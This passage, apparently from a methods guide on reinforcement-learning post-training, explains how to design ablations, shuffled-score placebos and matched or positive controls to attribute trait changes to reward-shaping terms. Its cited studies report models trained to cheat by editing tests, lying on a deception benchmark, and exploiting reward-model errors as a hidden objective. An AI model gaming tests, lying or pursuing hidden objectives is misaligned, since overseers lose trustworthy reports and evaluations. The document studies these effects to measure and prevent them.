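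One of the eight recipes had no error under either method, presumably because hacking never reached half of the responses within the run. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%, which is still good. But the simulator needs training runs on the same set of problems. Those took about 133 GPU-hours here, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. So the simulator can save money when a team has many recipes to compare, but it can't replace training altogether.

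### From headers to a new shaping term

An audit is meant to forecast how a run with the shaping term will differ from one without it. Wang and colleagues forecast the same kind of difference, between an edited reward and a placebo, but their policies had already had 600 steps of reinforcement learning and showed most of the features often. A new shaping term is usually applied to a policy that has not yet adapted to any reward and may rarely show the trait.

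Wang and colleagues' closest evidence for this case comes from 13 earlier changes to the same reward, including length penalties and spot checks by a stronger judge. Those runs started from a fine-tuned model with no previous reinforcement learning. The covariance ranked the 13 changes by their effect on rent with correlations of 0.91 at step 50 and 0.99 at step 150. However, they already knew the outcomes when they designed the calculation. The correlations for the gold score were much lower, between 0.28 and 0.51.

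Other groups have found the same pattern for traits that the reward does not directly target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) reports that Price equation estimates closely followed the actual changes in traits under GRPO. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 training runs and describes a method that predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The method combines how common a behaviour is at the start with its advantage under the reward, using one learning constant fitted to a single run. The developers then used the predictions to choose filters and reward changes to reduce unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

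A forecast of size depends more on the training set-up than a forecast of direction, because forecasting size requires a fitted constant. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a study of whether models switch strategy after their own failures, fitted one relationship across thirteen training recipes. That relationship predicted the result for a recipe that lay between the others, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes. SimHack did carry over from a smaller model to a larger one, though within one model family and one problem set. The models in these experiments mostly had under 5 billion parameters, so a team with a much larger model should refit the constant or forecast only the direction.

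The starting policy may also show no examples of the trait. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports 12 test cases in which the model never broke a required procedure before training but did so in 21 of 24 attempts afterwards. The model may well have been capable of it before training, since a handful of attempts per case can easily miss an occasional violation. Either way, the trait's covariance with the reward term in such a sample is exactly zero, and a forecast of no change based on it would have been badly wrong.

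Deception combines most of these difficulties. It is likely to be rare at the start, so the team would have to construct examples, and a model told to deceive may do it differently from one that learned to in training. The detector has to judge whether the model had reason to know that its statement was false, which a rule about markup cannot do. The covariance forecasts only what the detector flags, so the forecast can be right about those cases while total deception increases because training produced a kind the detector misses. None of these experiments forecast deception. If a shaping term clearly scores deceptive responses higher than honest ones, that is a good reason to change it before training, but a gap near zero is much weaker evidence that the term is safe.

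Self-correction is an easier case because it is common enough to sample and people can usually recognise it, although this takes more judgement than counting headers. If the thoroughness judge raises the covariance between self-correction and the reward, the puzzle team can reasonably expect more self-correction early in training than correctness alone would produce. The team has much less basis for predicting that the rate will reach 37%, or for estimating how much of that rate would come from the judge and how much from the puzzles.

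## Removing or randomising a shaping component

To find out how much of the rise in self-correction from 4% to 37% came from the judge and how much from the puzzles, the team needs more training runs with the judge's score removed or altered. It can alter the score by changing its weight, shuffling it among responses to the same puzzle, or replacing it with random numbers. Each option affects more than the judge's influence on self-correction, so a single comparison run can be misleading.

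### What each run isolates

Solving puzzles may teach self-correction, or the judge's preference may produce it. Adding any second score may also spread self-correction, whatever the score measures, because it adds random variation to the rewards. The table gives the final rate of self-correction expected under each explanation if it alone were right.

| Training run | The puzzles teach it | The judge's preference produces it | Random variation spreads it |
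|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Correctness only | About 37% | About 4% | About 4% |
| Thoroughness only | About 4% | About 37% | About 37% |
| Thoroughness at a quarter of its weight | About 37% | Between 4% and 37% | Between 4% and 37% |
| Thoroughness shuffled within each puzzle | About 37%, perhaps later | About 4% | About 37% |
| Random numbers instead of thoroughness | About 37%, perhaps later | About 4% | About 37% |

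The run with correctness only most closely matches the team's claim about what the model learns from the puzzles alone. But removing the score eliminates both the judge's preference and the variation in reward that came with it, while shuffling the scores eliminates only the preference.

Real results will probably fall between these extremes. Suppose self-correction ends at 12% with correctness only, 16% with shuffled scores and 37% with the full reward. The judge's score then adds 25 percentage points, 4 from the added variation and 21 from which responses the judge scores highly. If repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of four runs each has a standard error of 3.5 points. Four runs per version are therefore enough to detect the 21-point difference, but the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

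### Keeping the reward on the same scale

Removing a term can also change how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back. If a team multiplies every reward by a constant a, the training objective becomes

a · E[r] − β · KL = a · (E[r] − (β/a) · KL)

Multiplying the reward by a while keeping the KL coefficient at β gives the same optimal policy as keeping the original reward and changing the coefficient to β/a. Suppose a team's code gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and thoroughness 0.2, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. When the team deletes thoroughness, the weight on correctness rises to 1, which has the same effect as cutting β by a fifth. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a right answer by 7.4 instead of 5.0. Any change in self-correction could then be due to the stronger pressure towards right answers. The team can avoid this confound by leaving the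 weight on correctness at 0.8.

In the puzzle experiment, correctness keeps its weight of 1, but removing the judge causes a different problem under GRPO. Without the judge, groups whose answers are all correct give no reward signal, though the KL penalty still applies to them. These groups become more common as the model improves, so more and more groups contribute only the KL penalty. The training code may also discard such groups. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic scoring, notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. With DAPO, the run without the judge would also train on a different selection of puzzles from the run with it.

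Shuffling largely avoids these problems because each group keeps the same set of thoroughness scores. The team can also compare runs at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, in addition to equal numbers of steps. If the correctness-only run takes 1,000 steps to move as far as the full-reward run moved in 600, the team compares self-correction at those two points. Policies that have moved equally far may not have made equal progress, since some of the movement may be useless, so it is safer to report both comparisons.

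### Varying the weight

If the judge's preference produces self-correction, increasing the judge's weight should produce more of it. In the idealised policy, the judge multiplies the odds of self-correction by exp(w × 0.4/β), where w is its weight and 0.4 is the gap in thoroughness scores. With β at 0.05, the judge alone would bring self-correction to these levels.

| Weight of thoroughness | Self-correction |
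|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 51% |

The percentages rise faster and faster, but each extra 0.1 of weight multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The team should therefore plot the logarithm of the odds, which would rise in a straight line.

GRPO can hide a shaping component's effect when a team compares only nonzero weights. In groups where all responses have the same correctness score, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the component's weight, so self-correction may jump between a weight of zero and the smallest weight tested, then stay flat. Yu Wang's household agents showed this jump and plateau across a tenfold range of weights. A puzzle team that tried only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 might see no difference and wrongly conclude that the judge had no effect.

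Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and shaping term separately, and considering separate normalisation when the size of the shaping term is a deliberate control variable. The puzzle team could also vary the dose by applying the judge's score to a random quarter, half or all of the puzzles at each training step. Normalisation cannot cancel this change because GRPO normalises each group separately, so the dose changes how many groups the judge influences without changing its influence within those groups.

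The dose may also have to pass a threshold before it has any effect. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers planted loopholes in the scoring of arithmetic problems. When the scorer accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound scorer. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. Finding no effect at a low dose is therefore weak evidence that the full dose has none.

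### Why shuffled scores favour no trait on average

In a shuffled group, each response is equally likely to receive any of the group's thoroughness scores. Its expected score is therefore the group's mean, s̄, whether or not it contains a self-correction. If s′ᵢ is the shuffled score of response i, and gᵢ marks self-correction as before, then

E[Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(s′ᵢ − s̄)] = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)(s̄ − s̄) = 0

The expected covariance with self-correction and every other feature of the responses is zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change the conclusion for self-correction, because two equally correct responses are equally likely to receive each score and so have the same expected advantage.

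A single shuffle can still produce large advantages. Suppose a group has eight correct answers, and the judge gave 0.8 to the two with self-corrections and 0.4 to the other six. A correctness-only reward gives every response an advantage of zero, but adding the shuffled scores gives two randomly chosen responses an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58.

| Responses that receive the two high scores | Ways, out of 28 | Covariance of trait and advantage |
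|---|---|---|
| Both self-correcting responses | 1 | 0.43 |
| One self-correcting response and one other | 12 | 0.14 |
| Two responses without self-correction | 15 | −0.14 |

The average push over all 28 shuffles is exactly zero, but no single shuffle gives zero. The pushes partly cancel as groups accumulate, and over 100 such groups they would typically add up to about 4% of the push from the unshuffled judge. This calculation covers only the direct effect on self-correction. Every shuffle also makes some responses more likely at random, which can slow learning or change the policy in ways that don't cancel.

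Noise within a group seems to do more damage than noise that affects the whole group alike. In one coding study that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Shuffling the scores adds noise within groups, so the puzzle model may well learn more slowly.

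Scores should be shuffled only among responses to the same puzzle. If the judge scores all of those responses alike, this shuffle changes nothing. Shuffling across the batch would mix scores from different puzzles within each group and create variation that was absent from the judge's scores. Replacing the scores with random numbers would also create such variation, although this takes less compute because the run needs no judge.

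A judge that scores correct answers higher adds to the training pressure for correctness, and shuffling its scores across all answers removes that added pressure. To keep it, the team can shuffle scores separately among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. In either case, the team should draw a new shuffle every time, because if the random scores depended on the text, so that certain wordings always scored high, the model could learn to produce them.

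### Random rewards that raised accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2025 about what purely random rewards do. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, randomly giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Lowering the probability of a reward of 1 to 30% or even 0.1% still brought large gains, though at different speeds. When every response received 0, the model learned nothing because the rewards were always equal. Random rewards almost never improved the models outside the Qwen family, which came from Meta's Llama and the open OLMo series, and sometimes made them worse.

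The same experiment tracked a trait of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was writing Python code as part of its reasoning even though it couldn't run the code. Under coin-flip rewards, the share of responses with code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Under accurate rewards, the share also rose sharply but then gradually fell. If a researcher had added a bonus for code and used the coin-flip run as the control, the trait would have grown strongly in the control too, and the bonus would have seemed to matter less than it did.

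Part of the gain in accuracy came from the model using code more often. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. These results explain why using more code led to more right answers, but not why random rewards would make the model use more code.

#### Clipping

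Shao and colleagues attributed the rise in code reasoning and accuracy under random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the probability of each token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argued that this favours behaviour that is already common, even if the rewards carry no information. When they switched clipping off in three ways, code reasoning and accuracy no longer rose together, although further unclipped runs varied widely and some improved by chance. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they named clipping as the explanation.

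Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is not decisive, because under random rewards the ordinary signal averages out, while a small, consistent bias may not. Their repeated runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation.

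With random rewards, clipping did change the policy in another way, by making the model's outputs steadily less varied. Without clipping, they became more varied. The formula for the unclipped case contains the square of the step size, so the expected change doesn't disappear when the average advantage is zero. If the trait under study were the variety of a model's solutions, a random term could therefore alter it despite having no expected covariance with it.

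#### Contaminated benchmarks

Another explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Only accurate rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

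They also found that Qwen's starting score was misleadingly low. The base model did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without the template. A team that measures a trait before and after training could similarly overestimate the effect of training if the prompt format suppresses the trait at the start.

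Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. During training, Qwen became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, while its predictions of the full text got worse. Llama did not show this pattern. They could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on the contaminated problems by scaling the activity of particular neurons. This is good evidence that training can bring out memorised answers, but it applies less directly to coin-toss rewards, because the confidence measurements came from a model rewarded for incorrect answers. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, which they attribute to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

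#### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. If n of G responses are right, replacing accurate rewards with coin flips reduces the right answers' total reward, measured relative to the group mean, by an average of n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are. In line with this, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained about as much as Qwen, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not.

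The formula may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it can't by itself explain why those models improve. It gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are right, and coin-toss rewards give every model an average push of zero towards right answers. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, since Chen and colleagues report that both its base model and its teacher showed signs of exposure to MATH-500.

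In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues report a direct test. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after its developers switched to more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same saved responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards.

| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
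|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The problems were synthetic, so memorised benchmarks cannot explain all of the gain. The difference between the checkpoints cannot come from response quality, because both trained on the same responses. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has but seldom shows, provided that the prompt calls for it. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept a mathematics instruction in the prompt, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on held-out problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

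Gains varied enormously between runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, its best run went from 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points. The average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A team that trained only one random control would most likely have seen little or no gain, but could by chance have seen a very large one. This variation may also be why Wu and colleagues found no reliable gain on clean problems.

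#### What this means for a control run

None of these explanations accounts for every result. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not OLMo's gains on synthetic problems, and the experiments on clipping conflict with one another. Still, under any of these explanations, a random term could change a trait without favouring it on average.

The puzzle team therefore can't treat the shuffled-score run as a run without the second term. Code reasoning started at 65%, but self-correction starts at only 4%, so if clipping does favour common behaviour, shuffled scores might even suppress self-correction. Suppose it fell to 2% with shuffled scores and stayed at 4% with correctness only. Comparing against the shuffled run alone would overstate what the judge's preference added to the trait. The team needs both the shuffled run and the correctness-only run, each with several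 random seeds. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on different model families, because a reward that works on Qwen may have no effect on others.

### Terms that act together

Removing one component at a time can make it look as if neither of two jointly responsible components is responsible. Suppose the puzzle reward also had a bonus for length, and the final rates of self-correction were as follows.

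| | With length bonus | Without length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| With thoroughness score | 37% | 35% |
| Without thoroughness score | 34% | 5% |

Removing both the thoroughness score and the length bonus lowers self-correction by 32 points, while removing only the thoroughness score lowers it by 3 and removing only the length bonus lowers it by 2. Either term is enough to spread self-correction, so each seems almost irrelevant unless a run removes both. The number of combinations grows quickly with more components, but a fractional factorial design like that of Wang and colleagues requires running only some of them.

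Shao and colleagues rewarded any response that put an answer in the requested box, right or wrong. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 13.8 points and lowered that of a fine-tuned OLMo model. When they rewarded only boxed answers without Python, Qwen's gain disappeared, while the OLMo model improved by 8.9 points, probably because its code was usually bad and the new condition discouraged it. An ablation of the format reward would therefore have given opposite results depending on the model and on whether the no-Python condition was present.

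### Traits that only needed a start

If self-correction stays at 4% without the judge, the judge was necessary, but perhaps only at the beginning. When a model rarely checks its work, the correctness reward has few checks to reinforce. The judge might make checks common enough for the model to get good at them, after which the correctness reward could sustain the habit. Designers sometimes intend this, as in the robot training Bahrpeyma describes, where guidance dominates early and recedes as the robot becomes competent.

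To test whether the puzzles reinforce self-correction once the judge has established it, the team can train with the full reward until self-correction reaches, say, 15%, then set the judge's weight to zero and continue. If self-correction keeps growing, something other than the judge's current score is reinforcing it, most likely correctness, and the team could claim that the puzzles do reinforce it. Staying at 15% would be weaker evidence, since a habit can persist when nothing discourages it. A decline is also ambiguous if the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the starting model, which rarely corrected itself. The team can remove that pull by using the policy at the moment of the switch as the new reference.

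A model that starts with a behaviour may not keep it during training. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to use "wait", but it stopped using the word under their GRPO recipe.

Some shaping terms also change during training. Suppose the team retrains its judge every 200 steps on recent transcripts. The judge may reward self-correction more as the transcripts contain more of it, even if the original judge barely rewarded it. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing such a method with a run without shaping, a run with the best fixed shaping term, and a run in which the updates are frozen. If self-correction reached 12% without the judge, 20% with the original judge throughout and 37% with the retrained one, the updates would account for 17 of the 25 added percentage points, and an audit of the original judge would have missed those 17.

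If the judge retrains on transcripts from the shuffled run, it will differ from the judge in the full run, and the shuffle will no longer be the only difference between the two runs. The team can avoid this by saving each version of the judge from the full run and using it at the same step of the shuffled run.

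## Matched control conditions

A difference between two training runs is evidence about the shaping term only if the runs are otherwise alike. The puzzle team can directly match conditions such as the starting weights, the puzzles and the number of updates. How far the policy moves and how accurate it becomes are results of training, so the team can match these only by choosing the points at which to compare the runs.

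### What to keep equal

Both runs should start from the same checkpoint. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking them. One rule told the model to favour American products. They started reinforcement learning from two checkpoints of each model. The preference for American products differed between these checkpoints, so its change during reinforcement learning depended on the starting checkpoint.

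The runs should also use the same puzzles in the same order, since Deng and colleagues found that order alone can change when a behaviour takes hold. If the training code discards groups with tied rewards, the team should record which puzzles contributed to each update, because the two runs will discard different groups.

Sharing a random seed helps less than one might expect. After the first update the two policies differ, so they write different responses even to the same puzzle. If runs of one recipe vary with standard deviation σ, and runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, the difference between two such runs has standard deviation

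σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If σ is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is 7.1 points when the runs are uncorrelated and 5 points when ρ is 0.5. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but the team still needs repeated runs.

The difficulty of the base task affects how quickly a model learns anything else in the reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company secretly rewarded a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for using the word "silver". The visible task was to write short texts that followed rules such as "do not use any commas". When the model had to satisfy every rule at once to earn the visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 updates. When only the easiest rule counted, the model satisfied it from the start, and the word took 47 updates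 to reach half. With seven rules and credit for each, the model could improve gradually, and the word took 77 updates. A control run on easier or harder puzzles could therefore show a different rate of self-correction for reasons unrelated to the judge.

The team should apply the same trait detector to both runs and hide from human labellers which run each response came from. The detector may still make more errors on one run than the other. For example, a model trained with the thoroughness judge might learn to write "let me check" without checking anything, which would add false positives in that run only. Reading 100 flagged responses from each run would reveal these errors.

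The rule for discarding responses must also be the same in every arm. Khursheed and colleagues excluded one run from every evaluation because it stopped producing its reasoning on most turns and only 11% of its answers to one test were usable. Excluding it was sensible, but if a shaping term makes such breakdowns more likely, leaving them out hides one of its effects. The team should report how many runs it excluded from each arm.

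### Equal updates, equal distance or equal accuracy

Suppose the team has kept all of this equal and gets the following results. Distance is the KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats (natural-log units) per response.

| Run | Updates | Distance | Accuracy | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 8 | 60% | 12% |
| Full reward | 300 | 8 | 49% | 15% |
| Full reward | 800 | 20 | 60% | 32% |
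| Full reward | 1,000 | 25 | 63% | 37% |

At equal updates, the judge adds 25 percentage points of self-correction. At equal distance it adds 3, and at equal accuracy it adds 20.

The comparison at equal updates shows what would have happened if the team had followed the same recipe without the judge. It should be the main comparison because the team chooses the number of updates in advance. The comparison at equal distance shows whether the judge produces more self-correction for the same amount of change in the policy. But the judge may be why the policy moved so far, and matching on distance would then remove part of the effect the team wants to measure. Matching on accuracy has the same weakness if the judge also changes how fast the model learns the puzzles.

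The team can check whether the growth in self-correction required such a long distance. Moving a yes/no trait from rate p to rate q takes a KL divergence of at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising the self-correction rate from 4% to 37% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.56 nats from the starting policy. The full run moved 25 nats, so most of that movement wasn't needed for the increase, and the policy probably changed in many other ways. The team could extend the correctness-only run until it has also moved 25 nats. If self-correction then reaches 35%, the judge mainly sped up a change that the puzzles would have produced anyway. If it stays near 14%, the judge steered the policy towards self-correction. If the correctness-only run never reaches 25 nats, the team can only plot self-correction against KL divergence over the range that both runs cover.

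The number of updates can also change the result. In one experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 updates, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, while the models trained on the rules averaged between 51% and 71%, depending on the rules and the checkpoint. After 120 updates, the original model had reached 92% and the others averaged between 85% and 91%. The rules mostly delayed the change, but they would have seemed to give substantial protection if the experiment had stopped at 60 updates.

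### A placebo that the model can learn

Unlike the correctness-only run, a run with a placebo term includes a second score in the reward, but that score doesn't favour the trait. The placebo can be a set of shuffled scores or a retrained reward model like the one Wang and colleagues used as their baseline. A model can learn to raise its score from a judge but can't learn to raise shuffled scores, so the team could instead reward something learnable and apparently irrelevant, such as naming the puzzle's characters in alphabetical order.

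The placebo should have the same spread as the judge's score within a group of responses. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the placebo's have 0.5, the team multiplies the placebo by 0.4. The placebo's average doesn't matter under GRPO.

An irrelevant reward can still change the trait. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, nine other tracked words shifted by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20. The model seemed to be writing a different kind of story to fit the word in. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, had almost no such effect. Even random rewards made one Qwen model write more code, so no placebo can be assumed to be neutral. The puzzle team should therefore compute the placebo's within-prompt covariance with self-correction before training and again at a later checkpoint.

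### Ordinary training without the suspected feature

Almost any further training can change a trait, so if we compare the model only before and after training, we may attribute to the reward a change that other training would also have caused. Khursheed and colleagues' experiments on cheating show how much this can matter.

Khursheed and colleagues compared two versions of gpt-oss-20b that had learned the same five rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One version, "assigned rules", learned that the rules applied because its constitution said so. The other, "value-grounded rules", learned that they served American interests. Both then had 50 updates of reinforcement learning on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, in some cases by editing the tests. As a control, each version instead had 50 updates on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with the original tests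 restored before grading so that editing them earned nothing. The researchers measured lying with MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to tell someone something it believes is false.

| Lying rate | Before | After training that rewarded cheating | After ordinary bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 20.0% | 22.7% |

Khursheed and colleagues note that ordinary bug fixing also raises lying. In the assigned-rules model, lying rose by 10.8 percentage points after training that rewarded cheating on code and by 6.6 points, about three fifths as much, after bug fixing. In the value-grounded model, it rose more after bug fixing than after training that rewarded cheating. Without the bug-fixing results in the last column, the natural conclusion would have been that rewarding a model for cheating on code also teaches it to lie,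 at least when it has learned its rules as bare assignments.

In an earlier stage of the same study, lying fell while the models learned the rules from documents and examples, then returned close to its original level after reinforcement learning rewarded them for following the rules. Reinforcement learning may therefore have undone some of the models' honesty training regardless of what it rewarded.

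The control doesn't rule out an effect of rewarded cheating on lying. It had one run per model, while the training that rewarded cheating had three. For the assigned-rules model, one of those three was discarded. The remaining gap of 4.2 points in that model could be chance or a real effect. The control also used different tasks, so it changed more than the opportunity to cheat. The same programming tasks with the loopholes closed would have been a closer match.

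The same control gives clear evidence that the reward increased cheating itself in the assigned-rules model. On programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating, this model cheated 52% of the time after training that rewarded cheating and 0.5% of the time after training on ordinary bug fixing. The value-grounded model cheated 13% and 6.4% of the time, respectively, a much less convincing difference given the single control run.

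Some of the study's other controls came closer to changing one thing at a time. To test whether the rule against causing harm slowed the spread of harmful answers, Khursheed and colleagues deleted that rule and repeated the whole procedure. After 60 updates, the model without the rule answered 58.7% of the rewritten requests harmfully, within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for models that had learned it. The rule therefore probably did not cause the delay, although a comparison with the original gpt-oss-20b alone would have suggested that it did.

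In another arm, they mixed questions about the rules into the training that rewarded cheating, and rewarded answers that followed the rules. This added about a third more text to each update, so they ran a control that added the same number of ordinary chat requests instead. On a test of whether models game simple writing tasks, the two models cheated 26% and 24% of the time after training with the rule questions, compared with 37% for both after training with the chat requests, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. But the rule questions did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks.

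### A trait that the team rewards on purpose

If self-correction rises equally with and without the judge, the judge may have had no effect, or the team's methods may have missed it. A positive control helps tell these apart. The team deliberately rewards a trait and checks that the audit predicts a rise before training and that the detector finds one afterward.

Prime Intellect's experiments use this design, because the company knew exactly which word it had rewarded and a program could count it. The total reward was

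(1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

where the hidden score was 1 if the word appeared and 0 if not, and w was its weight. In one set of experiments, Prime Intellect included a control with w at zero. The formula lowers the weight of the visible task as it raises that of the word, so this control differs from the other runs in two ways. The puzzle team can avoid that by leaving the weight on correctness at 1.

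A positive control should start out about as rare as the trait under study and run for as long.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Updates until half of responses used it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by update 100. The starting rates are rough, since those of the rarest words would correspond to just one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses. Still, a 20-update test with the word "forgotten" would have succeeded easily without showing whether the same test could detect an effect on a much rarer trait.

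Counting a word is also easier than recognising self-correction. The puzzle team could instead give a bonus to every response that its own detector flags. If the detector's count did not rise, something would be wrong with the training or the bonus. If it did rise, people should read a sample of the flagged responses, because the model may have learned to trigger the detector without correcting itself. If the team wants to claim that the judge has little effect, the bonus should also be no stronger than the smallest effect the team wants to rule out.

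### Keeping the tested behaviours out of the reward

Another approach is to reward some behaviours and measure different ones. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted to train a model to do whatever it believed reward models scored highly. Repeating rewarded behaviours would not have shown that the model was doing this, so they needed to measure behaviours that the reward never covered.

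Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on 522,670 artificial documents about these errors, then on example responses that exploited 47 of them, and finally with a reward for exploiting the same 47. The other five errors included favouring poems followed by rhymes about the poem, and discussions of law that end with advice to call 911. The researchers used another model to remove examples in which any of these five could have applied. The table gives the share of suitable occasions on which the model showed each group of behaviours.

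| | Original model | After documents | After examples | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 rewarded behaviours | 23% | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Five held-out behaviours | 17% | 20% | 34% | 45% |

The rate of the held-out behaviours rose by 28 percentage points, although none of them was rewarded. In a run that skipped the documents but kept the later stages, it rose only from 17% to 20%. Two other sets of five held-out behaviours gave similar results.

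The documents therefore exposed the model to the held-out behaviours in another way, by naming all 52 and describing them as favoured by reward models. This was part of the design for the claim that Marks and colleagues wanted to test. According to Anthropic's summary of the same title, the only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that they all score highly. But the experiment would not support a claim that the five behaviours arose from the reward alone.

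The documents may also have taught the behaviours more directly, because they said that language models learn to exploit such errors. The behaviours rose only slightly after training on the documents, which suggests otherwise, but Marks and colleagues had put a marker at the start of each document to stop the model from imitating the documents in conversation. In a version without the marker, the documents alone did make the behaviours more common. Later training might therefore have brought out behaviours that the documents had taught and the marker had suppressed.

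Marks and colleagues considered other explanations and found a few misclassified examples that did show held-out behaviours. The run without documents doesn't rule these out as a cause, because that model also learned the 47 rewarded behaviours less well. It was not matched on the reward level it reached, so it may have learned less from every example, including the misclassified ones. They therefore trained another model without any example responses, and its held-out behaviours still rose. But in that run the reward applied to whole responses, so a held-out behaviour could be reinforced whenever it appeared alongside a rewarded one. Marks and colleagues think it more likely that such pairings occurred because the model associated both behaviours with high scores from reward models.

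The puzzle team could use a similar design, rewarding only arithmetic checks and measuring how often the model rereads the clues. It would first have to confirm that the judge did not also favour rereading, and then see how often the two kinds of check occurred in the same response. If they usually occurred together, rewarding one would also reinforce the other.

### Which runs to pay for

Repeating a run uses budget that could go to a new arm. Two of Khursheed and colleagues' runs used the same recipe on the same assigned-rules model, which had learned to prefer cheeses on a list. After training, one run chose a listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions and the other on 46.4%. Lying may vary less between runs, but a single control run can't show whether it does.

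If each run's result has standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of n₁ and n₂ runs has a standard error of σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Three runs of the main recipe and one control give a standard error of 1.15σ, while two of each give σ with the same total number of runs. The control therefore needs repeating as much as the main recipe, although teams tend to repeat the run they care about.

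With only two runs, the puzzle team should train once with the full reward and once with correctness only. It can test the detector without another training run by inserting checks into existing responses and seeing whether the detector finds them. If repeated runs usually vary by about 5 points, a 25-point difference between the two runs would be hard to attribute to chance, but the team would need an estimate of that variation from earlier work.

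The best use of a third run depends on the first two, so the team should write down the rule beforehand:

- If self-correction rises with correctness only, repeat that run with a new seed, because the claim now rests on it.
- If it rises only with the full reward, shuffle the judge's scores, unless the team is content to say that the reward as a whole produced the trait.
- If it rises in neither run, reward it on purpose to find out whether the set-up could have detected a rise.

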